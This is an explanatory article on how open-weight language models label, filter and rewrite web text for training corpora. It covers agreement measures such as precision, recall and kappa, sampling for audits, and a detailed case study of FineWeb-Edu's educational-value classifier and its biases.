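# Open-weight language models as data filters and rewriters, and how far their judgements can be trusted

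## How a language model labels, filters and rewrites text, and how its judgement is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text by training on very large collections of it. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses up to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), mostly from the web. Much of the web makes poor training material, such as menus, advertisements, broken tables and pages written only for search engines. People cannot read that much text, so for years developers removed the worst of it with simple rules, such as dropping lines without closing punctuation. Since about 2024, many have handed part of the work to language models. These are often open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and keep unchanged. Researchers with far smaller collections, such as a few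 hundred interview excerpts to sort by theme, use the same models in much the same way.

Labelling a text means giving it a score or a category. A filter is a rule that keeps or removes texts according to their labels. A rewriter is a model that turns a source text into a new version for use as training data. Because filters depend entirely on labels, and builders often use labels to choose which texts to rewrite, many later problems start with the labels.

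### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a crawler has saved a page from a site that rents out holiday cottages in Cornwall. The page opens with a cookie notice and a menu. After that it has four decent paragraphs on why most coasts have two high tides a day, a table of tide times whose columns have run together, and a line of special offers for October.

The builder picks an instruction-tuned model, a language model trained further to follow written instructions, to serve as the annotator model, and writes a scoring prompt. For educational value, the prompt might describe a scale from 0 to 5 on which a page earns one point for any relevant information, another for some attention to the subject, a third for being coherent enough to use in a lesson, and so on. The page's text follows, then a request for a short justification and a last line in a fixed form, such as "Educational score: 3".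 Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used an additive prompt like this for FineWeb-Edu, the best-known corpus built this way.

A prompt can ask for more than one number. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *propella-1* that a single score mixes qualities a builder may want to keep separate. For example, a closely reasoned legal analysis may score low as teaching material, and a good lesson may be surrounded by marketing. Their small open models label each document for 18 properties, including commercial bias, reasoning depth and the presence of personal data. The tide page might be labelled moderately educational, mildly commercial and damaged in extraction, and a builder could filter on any combination of these labels.

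A script then has to read the answer, and this is where the first errors occur. If the script can only read a digit and the model ends with "three out of five", there is no score. Large models rarely make this mistake and small ones make it more often, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the report on a web corpus by the company Essential AI, which counts an unreadable reply as an empty label. Idahl and colleagues prevent unreadable replies by restricting the model's output to valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) with permitted values in every field, though those values can still be wrong.

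A model good enough to label well is usually too slow to label everything, so the builder has it label a sample and trains a much smaller model, called a distilled classifier, to imitate those labels. The small model then scores the whole corpus. Essential AI used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to label about 105 million web documents, and trained a model with half a billion parameters on a sample of the results. The small model ran 50 times faster. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 accounted for a factor of 10, the smaller size for a factor of 3.6, and leaving out the long prompt for a factor of 1.4. The small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run these models). At the large model's measured speed, the job would have taken about 4.7 million hours.

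The next step is to choose a threshold, the score at which the filter starts to keep or remove texts. If the classifier gives the tide page 3.2, the page stays with a threshold of 3 and goes with a threshold of 4. The page itself doesn't determine which threshold is right, and a small change in the threshold can change a corpus a great deal. As a comparison for its own labels, Essential AI trained a simple classifier to find pages about mathematics and tested it on pages from a list of trusted mathematics sites. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 74.6% of those pages and kept 3.8% of the whole crawl. With a threshold of 0.1, it found 98.5% of them and kept 47.9% of the crawl.

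The tide page has passed the filter with its cookie notice and ruined table, and a rewriter can now work on it. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders interventions by strength. The lightest deletes worthless lines, which would remove the cookie notice and the October offers. A stronger one repairs grammar, layout and tables without changing the meaning. The strongest adds explanation to make the text more instructive. The stronger the intervention, the more opportunity the model has to invent content. To rebuild the tide table, the model has to decide which time belongs to which day, and it may guess where the source no longer shows this. If prompted to expand the lesson, it may add a paragraph on spring and neap tides that nothing in the source supports. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rewrite avoids adding, dropping or altering anything of substance in its source.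 Rewriting can also damage a page that had nothing wrong with it, so Huang and colleagues have their system leave some passages untouched.

### Why builders choose open weights, and what they give up

Cost is the most obvious reason to label text with an open-weight model, because the user pays for the machines but no fee per document. The largest propella-1 model, with four billion parameters, labels 27 documents a second on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU, or a million documents in about ten hours. On a supercomputer with 3,936 older GPUs, Idahl and colleagues labelled some 500 million documents in three and a half hours. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, the best closed models are still used for the hardest tasks, but the cost of a task falls steeply once a permissively licensed open model can do it. Scoring web pages is the sort of task that open models take over early.

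Open-weight models let researchers keep medical notes or interview transcripts on their institution's own computers, a privacy benefit that matters less to corpus builders. Licence terms also favour open-weight models. Companies that sell access to closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the output, and both distilled classifiers and rewritten corpora depend on training models on output. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 contain no such clause, although some open-weight licences carry conditions of their own. Content filters on hosted services can also block the documents that matter most to anyone building a filter against harmful text. Idahl and colleagues drew their training labels from several leading models, but the content filters on some of these services blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand.

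A downloaded open-weight model also makes labels easier to audit, because it does not change. Another group can run the same prompt over the same texts years later and look for where errors arose. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, after which nobody may be able to reproduce its labels.

In exchange, builders accept a somewhat weaker model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models using an index that puts those from different years on one scale. He measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

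A lag of a few months on general benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a model labels text. On one task in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), sorting 1,097 laboratory tests by format, seven models, some open and some closed, agreed with one another almost perfectly. Larger models do not always label better, either. Essential AI compared candidate annotators by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.74, the 72-billion model 0.70 and the 14-billion model 0.53. A builder therefore has to test the candidates on the task itself. These models date from 2024, and the ranking may not hold for their successors.

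Open-weight models also tend to be released without a description of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Builders can't learn from rerunning such a model where its preferences came from, or whether it saw the test documents during training. Mozilla also mentions a more open model, from a public consortium in Switzerland that released its training data and code along with the weights.

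### Precision, recall and kappa

To find out whether a filter works, someone has to label a sample by hand and compare. With a yes-or-no label there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an unwanted document that the filter flags, and a false positive (FP) is an acceptable one that it flags by mistake. A false negative (FN) is an unwanted document that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is an acceptable one that it leaves alone. Two ratios follow:

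precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% are unwanted. A filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it wrongly flags one acceptable document in twenty.

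| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter gets right, is 950,000 out of 1,000,000, or 95%. Precision is 9,500 out of 59,000, or about 16%, so about five of every six flagged documents are acceptable. Acceptable documents outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. A filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%.

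Whether a precision of 16% is acceptable depends on how the flagged documents are used. If the builder deletes them from a web corpus, the corpus loses 5% of its good text, which is often tolerable. If the builder keeps them, for instance as a collection of threatening messages for a sociologist to study, 84% of the collection will not be threatening messages.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise anyway:

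κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected from two labellers who assign labels at the same rates as the real ones but without looking at the documents. In the example, the filter flags 5.9% of documents and 1% are actually unwanted, so the two would agree on "unwanted" in 0.059 × 0.01 of cases and on "acceptable" in 0.941 × 0.99, for a total of 0.9322. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.9322) / (1 − 0.9322), or about 0.26, much lower than the 95% observed agreement. Real studies show the same drop. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in the recorded runs of AI agents. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.47. The formula implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance alone.

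Precision and kappa both depend on the mix of documents as well as on the filter. If the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is run on a test set in which half the documents are unwanted, precision rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90. Builders often balance their hand-labelled sets like this because a rare kind of text would otherwise hardly appear. Figures from a balanced set must be reweighted before they apply to the real corpus. Some researchers use other coefficients when labels are rare. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), for example, reports Gwet's AC1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient beside F1.

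Plain kappa treats a 2 in place of a 3 as just as bad as a 0 in place of a 5, so for ordered scores many teams, including Idahl and colleagues, use a weighted kappa that penalises large misses more heavily. The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. This suits a builder who only wants the best tenth of a corpus, but it can badly mislead one who uses a fixed threshold. If a model gives every page exactly one point more than a person would, its Spearman correlation with that person is 1, but a threshold of 3 lets in every page that the person scored 2.

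An average over many labels can hide a large drop in one of them. When Essential AI replaced its large annotator model with the small distilled one, mean kappa on a random sample fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. But kappa for the label that marks leftovers of faulty text extraction fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while kappa for reasoning depth rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Anyone who trusted the mean and filtered the corpus on extraction faults would have used a largely unreliable label.

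### How large a sample, and who may see what

The usual formula for the number of items to check is

n = Z² p (1 − p) / e²

where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the proportion to estimate and e the margin of error. With p at 0.5, the least favourable case, and a margin of five percentage points, n comes to 385. The team behind *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, chose 385 pairs of queries and songs for human review on exactly this reasoning. The size of the corpus does not enter the formula. For one overall percentage, 385 random items serve as well for a billion documents as for a million.

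A random sample of 385 documents is too small to estimate recall in the example corpus, because it would contain only about four unwanted documents. Estimating a recall near 95% to within five points takes about 73 unwanted documents, which at a rate of 1% means labelling some 7,300 random ones. Samples can also be too small for subgroups. Idahl and colleagues tested models that support 57 languages on 3,000 documents, which would be about 53 per language if split evenly. They say their samples for single languages may be too small to show differences in reliability.

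If a random sample of 100 items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With an error rate of p, the chance that all 100 items are right is (1 − p) to the power of 100, which drops to 5% only when p reaches about 3%. In general, if n random items contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In a corpus of a million documents, a 3% error rate would mean 30,000 errors.

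The rule matters most when estimating how many unwanted documents a filter has missed. Suppose the builder checks 1,000 random documents from the unflagged pile of 941,000 and finds none that are unwanted. This is likely, since the pile contains only 500 such documents. But the sample is also compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 2,800 missed documents, which would make the recall 77% instead of 95%. Precision is easier to check, because a few hundred documents from the flagged pile are enough.

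This arithmetic holds only if the sample is random. Crawled files are often sorted by site or date, so the first thousand documents may come from only a few sources. Choosing documents that look doubtful overstates the error rate, and choosing easy ones understates it. A builder who has revised the prompt until it worked on certain documents needs different ones for the test. Sampling separately from each label or score is fine as long as the reported figures weight each group by its share of the full dataset.

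The person who labels the sample should not see the model's answer first, because it can sway their label and inflate the model's score. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They had crowdworkers assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccination in New York, with five workers to each excerpt, and took the majority label as the truth. One group worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by the closed model GPT-4 or the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when measured against the unaided labels, but both scored 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen that model's suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the workers had moved towards the suggestions. On one theme, the count rose from 4 excerpts to 19. The suggestions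 did not save time. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so the effect may be smaller with experts or clearer labels.

People checking suggested labels can miss errors even when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each value they rejected, they made fewer corrections and let more wrong values stand. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

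Blind checking takes little effort to arrange. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a useful variant, in which annotators see the model's output only after recording their own first judgement. Those first judgements can be used to measure agreement, and the model can still catch what people overlook. In that project, for example, it caught an Italian remark about food that the annotators had not marked as a sign of a vegetarian speaker.

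### Random noise and systematic error

The errors of two annotator models with the same kappa can cause very different damage, depending on whether they are random or systematic. Random label noise is unrelated to a text's content or source, whereas systematic errors are more common in some kinds of text.

Suppose an annotator model mislabels one page in five, purely at random. A classifier trained on its labels behaves roughly like a majority vote among similar pages. Among pages much like the one about tides, the majority label is right about 90% of the time with three pages, about 99% with eleven, and almost always with a few hundred, because the correct labels outnumber the random errors. Now suppose instead that the model marks down any page with holiday offers, so that pages like the tides page reliably get a 2 where a careful person would give a 3. More data won't correct this error,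 because the new labels repeat it. The classifier becomes more likely to learn the wrong score, which it then applies to billions of pages.

Averaging corrects for random labelling errors in the classifier's decision about a typical page, but not in a count of unwanted documents. In the corpus with 1% unwanted documents, a model that flipped 5% of all labels at random would flag 5.9% of documents, however large the corpus. To get an accurate count, researchers need a statistical correction based on the hand-labelled sample.

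Kappa cannot separate the two kinds of error, but a table showing which labels the model confuses with each other often can. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model and a person judged 521 fields from machine-written references and agreed on 80.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two patterns in the model's judgements. It marked every mismatch in publication type as a fabrication, where the human guideline allowed a partial match for related types, and it treated the identifiers of a preprint and its published version as belonging to different works. Replacing the model's labels with the human ones changed the overall accuracy on the sample by less than 0.2 percentage points, though in another study the same patterns could have changed the main result. The IncompeBench reviewers found that their model tended to be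 lenient. Its most common mistake was to call an irrelevant song slightly relevant, so its errors were concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

Comparison with another language model is a common but poor way to find errors of this kind. Essential AI used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its gold standard. Idahl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, and they acknowledge that high agreement could mask errors that their models share with the reference. The near-perfect agreement among seven models on laboratory tests is open to the same doubt, because kappa stays high if all seven misread a category in the same way.

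### When people disagree

All these measures treat the human label as correct, but people disagree with one another, more on some labels than on others. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) compared two human annotators and a model on news topics, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. For sport and for weather, agreement was above 0.90, both between the annotators and with the model. For economy, business and finance, it averaged 0.43, again both between the annotators and with the model. For religion, lifestyle and society, the annotators agreed with each other clearly better than the model agreed with them. Only this last result is evidence against the model. The low agreement on the economy label comes mainly from how the label is defined, so a better model would not fix it.

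A model's agreement with people is therefore best compared with people's agreement with each other, since a kappa of 0.5 is nearly impossible to interpret alone. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.52 with a human expert on the hardest label, while two human experts reached 0.54 with each other. In AlphaDiana, the model agreed with the two annotators slightly better on average (0.54) than they did with each other (0.47). This does not mean the model is more accurate than a person, because its labels may fall between those of two people who err, or differ, in opposite directions. The model matched one annotator on 84.5% of decisions and the other on 91.5%, so a team that had hired only one of them would have published a noticeably different accuracy depending on which one it hired.

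Some disagreements over labels, such as whether a page contains a telephone number, can be settled by checking the page again. For educational value or the tone of a review, there may be no fact to check, only a written guideline and the people who apply it. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, accepts that several answers to the same item can be plausible, but attributes part of its low agreement to the study's design. It concludes that neither the human nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier, and recommends validating model labels case by case. Where opinions legitimately differ, a majority vote discards the disagreement, so it is better to keep every annotator's label. A model that returns one score for each page supplies a single consistent reading of the guideline. If the model is open-weight and fixed, others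 can reproduce that reading exactly, which makes it easier to examine but doesn't make it more correct.

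## FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered by one model's scores for educational value

Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, score web pages for educational value. The scores were consistent, and dataset builders still rely on them. The team used them to cut FineWeb, its corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, to the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already filtered training data in a similar way, but they published neither their classifiers nor the filtered text. Hugging Face published its classifier and filtered text, along with the prompt and the scored pages, so outsiders can check much of the work.

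### From 460,000 scored pages to 1.3 trillion tokens

Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 pages at random from a single crawl of early 2024. Llama received each page with an additive prompt, under which a page collects up to five points, one for each of these criteria:

1. The page contains some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising surrounds it.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially, in a muddle or mixed with other material.
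3. It suits educational use and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. It is coherent, but may be incomplete or too hard in places for schoolchildren.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial at no more than grade-school level, clearly written, with substantial content such as exercises and little that is irrelevant.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning in an easy style and nothing non-educational or complex.

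Llama then had to justify its total in up to 100 words and end with the score.

The team tried several prompt formats and found that the additive one worked best. They explain that it lets the model check each criterion in turn and build the score step by step, whereas a single rating makes it fit the page into a predefined category. They set the level at school knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A page on an advanced subject can therefore lose points however good it is. The criteria are also less additive than they look. The second describes a flawed page, so an excellent lesson doesn't literally meet it, and from the third onwards each point depends on subject, level, style and clutter together. Idahl and colleagues object to single scores because they mix qualities in this way.

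*FineWeb*, the Hugging Face team's longer online report, mentions that the team also tried two Mixtral models (open-weight models from the French company Mistral) and a jury that pooled their scores with Llama's. It states that Llama alone gave "the most reliable results" but includes no measure of reliability.

The distilled classifier is about as simple as such a model can be. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns a page x into a list of numbers e(x) that represents its content, and the classifier computes

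score = w · e(x) + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in e(x), and b is a constant. Penedo and colleagues fitted w and b to 410,000 of Llama's scores and left the embedding model frozen, that is, unchanged. This makes training cheap, but the classifier can only use distinctions that the embedding already contains. If a correct and an incorrect explanation of the tides have nearly the same embedding, no choice of weights will separate them.

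The embedding model also reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. With ordinary settings, the score of a long page therefore depends on its opening, and on the page about Cornish tides the cookie notice and menu would take up some of those tokens. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), which uses the classifier as a baseline, avoids this problem by scoring each chunk of a text separately and averaging the results.

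The team rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with a 3 or more, so a raw score of 2.5 was enough. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs, and the filter removed about 92% of it. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens include many near-duplicates, because Penedo and colleagues had removed duplicates only within each of the 96 crawls. Removing them across all crawls had not helped their models. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that removing near-duplicates across crawls would leave only about 0.2 trillion tokens.

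### What the F1 of 82% measures

The classifier's reported F1 is 82% at a threshold of 3. Penedo and colleagues measured it on about 50,000 pages held out of training and treated Llama's scores as the truth, so the figure reflects how well the classifier imitates Llama. They also used these pages to choose among versions of the classifier, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

The published 82% for how well the classifier imitates Llama is probably an average over two classes, the educational pages and the pages to be removed. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the model card published with the classifier, compares its scores with Llama's on 46,867 held-out pages. Llama gave 4,339 of them a 3 or more. The classifier kept 3,513, of which 2,679 were among Llama's. For educational pages, that is a precision of 76%, a recall of 62% and an F1 of 68%. The F1 is 97% for the pages to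 be removed, which are far more common and far easier to get right, and the mean of the two F1s is 83%. Reading the 82% as the quality of the kept pages would be too optimistic, since by Llama's scores about a quarter of them don't belong there and nearly four in ten of the pages that do belong are missing.

Most of these errors are small. Nearly nine in ten confuse a 2 with a 3. The model card attributes much of the disagreement to noise in Llama's scores. That may well be right, but it would also make the test less reliable, because the test treats those scores as correct.

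Llama's labels also contain errors, and the F1 doesn't measure how these combine with the classifier's. For example, a panel of teachers might call 100 of 1,000 pages educational, while an annotator model labels 120 educational, 80 of them correctly. A classifier trained on the annotator's labels might also keep 120 pages, including 90 of the annotator's 120. Measured against the annotator's labels, the classifier's precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. How many of the teachers' 100 pages it keeps depends on which 30 of the annotator's pages it dropped and which 30 others it added.

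| Where the classifier departs from the annotator | Teachers' pages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 61 | 51% | 61% |
| Where the annotator was wrong, as far as possible | 100 | 83% | 100% |
| Where the annotator was right | 50 | 42% | 50% |

The annotator has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, so the classifier may be better or much worse than the model it learned from. The second row is an extreme case, but a classifier moves toward it when the annotator's errors are random rather than systematic.

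Only human scores can show which case applies. Penedo and colleagues report no comparison of Llama's scores with people's in the paper or its supplement, *FineWeb Datasheet*. For JQL, the subject of the next section, people did score a sample of these pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran a smaller check in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, in which three master's students scored each of 100 pages by the original criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version of the annotator. If that gap held across the corpus, people would give a score nearer to 2 to a page that Llama puts at the threshold.

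This result probably does not hold across the corpus. The two researchers picked pages where style easily affected the classifier's score. They also sampled evenly across Llama's scores, although only about 2% of ordinary pages get a 4 or a 5. Pages chosen for one rater's high scores tend to get lower scores from another. The result is therefore decent evidence that Llama overrates some kinds of page, but weak evidence of how much it overrates pages on average.

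### A threshold set by benchmarks

To choose the threshold, Penedo and colleagues filtered the corpus at 2, 3 and 4, trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each version, and compared their benchmark scores. The version filtered at 3 had the best average. Higher thresholds gave better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly worse ones on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The threshold of 3 is therefore a compromise between two groups of benchmarks, and a team that cared about other tests could have used the same educational scores to build a different corpus. A threshold of 2 also did well, and Hugging Face released that version too, with 5.4 trillion tokens.

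For the main test, the team trained two models of the same size, one on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the other on unfiltered FineWeb. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school, university and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Random guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing rose from 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion. Filtering slightly lowered the score on HellaSwag, another benchmark.

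These are large gains for a change of data alone. The largest came on questions written for schoolchildren, which is also the level named in the prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better text and how much from text that resembles the test. The gains may also depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered mainly by rules, on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 points higher with FineWeb-Edu than with RefinedWeb, but models with a billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower.

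### What the filter favoured and removed

To see which topics had gained share, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 samples from each corpus, grouped them by similarity and had Llama 3.1 70B name the groups. "Education, Learning, Teaching" rose by 3.2 percentage points, "History, Culture, Politics" by 2.2 and "Health, Medicine, Biology" by 1.8. The largest losses were in "Business, Finance, Law" (3.2 points), film and entertainment (2.8) and "Places, Travel, Real Estate" (2.5). Recipes and sports lost about two points each. The tides page could be grouped with travel, because it is on a travel site, or with "Weather, Climate, Science", which fits its content and gained 0.8 points.

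The builders wanted much of this. The side effects show up more clearly in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team used Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources, to measure the perplexity of models trained on each corpus.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
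|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, physical sciences | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Wikipedia, mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts scientific text better and conversation worse. It also predicts tweets much worse, as expected, since few tweets resemble school lessons. The effect is larger for tweets in African American English, whose perplexity was 2.5 times that of white-aligned tweets before filtering and 3.0 times afterwards. The prompt contains no instruction to penalise the dialect, but it favours text that could appear in a textbook, and little text in African American English does. Perplexity doesn't measure how a finished model would treat people who write this way, particularly if its developers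 add other data, but a model that predicts a dialect poorly starts at a disadvantage.

Rewriting a page in a different style can also change its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. About 6 or 7% of the pages crossed the threshold of 3 from below, which is a large share for a filter that keeps about 8% of the web.

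The two researchers call this a vulnerability, and it is one if someone wants to get text past the filter. It is less clear evidence of error, because the prompt explicitly rewards coherence and a clear style, and a tidied page may be better teaching material. The rewriter may also have changed more than the style, as they acknowledge. Still, an encyclopedic tone doesn't turn a page of celebrity gossip into a lesson, and the classifier cannot check facts, which could offset a good impression.

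### The same pages with other annotators

Hugging Face had published the scored pages, so others could score the same pages with a different model. Su and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, used Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B to score the same 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a classifier on each model's scores, with the same embedding model and training settings as before. They also tested the classifier from DCLM, another filtered web corpus. That classifier was based on a different idea of quality, and its examples of good text were instruction-style data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

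For each classifier, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using the pages that classifier rated as high quality in 13 crawls. The last column of the table shows their average recalculated without one test, Social IQA.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high | MMLU | Average of nine other tests | Without Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (Llama 3) | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
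| Mixtral labels | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron labels | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Last three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

Changing the annotator greatly affected how much text counted as good, with Nemotron's labels letting through 1.75 times as much as Llama's. Average scores would not have revealed this difference. The three educational classifiers averaged 1.19, 1.17 and 1.18 on the 100,000 pages of the Wikipedia experiment, and all three scored the encyclopedic versions higher.

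The benchmark results don't settle which annotator is best, because the differences are small and the ranking depends on one test. FineWeb-Edu leads the four single classifiers on the nine-test average, but only because of Social IQA, a test of social common sense with three possible answers. The Nemotron and DCLM models scored about 34% on it, close to guessing, and the others about 46%. Without that test, DCLM comes first and FineWeb-Edu third. Other choices can matter far more. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu as released, it scored 42.9 on MMLU. It scored 55.4 when trained on pages that the same classifier chose from NVIDIA's own, more thoroughly deduplicated extraction of the web.

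The classifiers also selected very different pages. In one crawl from 2021, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers between them rated 11.4 million documents as high quality. Both selected only 10.1% of these, while FineWeb-Edu alone selected 35.4% and DCLM alone 54.4%. The DCLM classifier therefore rejected more than three quarters of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepted, yet models trained on the two selections had similar ability. This means "high quality" can't be a single property that both classifiers detect with a little noise.

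Su and colleagues made use of this disagreement by combining the three classifiers. They ranked all documents by each classifier, cut each ranking into 20 equal buckets numbered 0 to 19, and gave every document the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a high rank from one classifier was enough. The top bucket would have held 5% of the documents if the classifiers had agreed perfectly, and 15% if their top choices had not overlapped at all. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests little agreement at the top, though comparing tokens with documents is rough. The combination raised the share of text rated high to 25% with no loss on the benchmarks, which matters to builders who would otherwise have to repeat the same text many times in a long training run.

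Taking the maximum admits every page that any one classifier overrates, a drawback that benchmarks may not show. Su and colleagues tested how useful the ranks were by continuing the training of a partly trained model with text from different buckets. Bucket 19 was clearly the best, but buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed.

Su and colleagues left the original FineWeb-Edu classifier out of the combination because it had been trained on the output of Llama 3, whose licence raised a problem for them. The new versions didn't add the missing human check. NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*, the model card for one of them, describes its labels as synthetic and gives the benchmark results from Nemotron-CC as its evaluation.

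### The 2024 scores in 2026

Llama 3 is an old model, but its scores are still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new language model trained on FineWeb-Edu as its source of high-quality educational pages. FinePhrase, a rewriting project covered in a later section, also uses the scores. Researchers have also used the prompt on pages in other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied it to 500,000 German pages, with the newer Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator and the same threshold of 3, but also scored the pages for coherence and information value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) added only the language of the page to the original wording.

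Some researchers use the classifier to measure the web's educational quality. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined whether that quality had fallen as more sites blocked crawlers. It found that the share of FineWeb tokens with a score of 3 or more rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The web may have become more educational, but the rise could also reflect more machine-written prose, because the classifier rewards an encyclopedic style. Hugging Face had noticed that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common in crawls after early 2023.

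The clearest case is *DAiSy* (2026), a November paper on choosing training data while a model trains. Its target for high-quality text is pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored at 4 or more. The classifier's high scores do mostly agree with Llama's. In the held-out sample on the model card, the classifier gave 488 pages a 4 or more, and Llama had scored 307 of them that high and only eight below 3. Progress towards this target therefore means choosing text closer to what one 2024 model rated as good material for schoolchildren.

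Builders who want a different standard can keep FineWeb-Edu's scale and change the source of the labels. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring model that, like FineWeb-Edu's, rates pages from 0 to 5 for school use, but was trained on material annotated by people.

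## JQL, a test of open models against hand-scored documents

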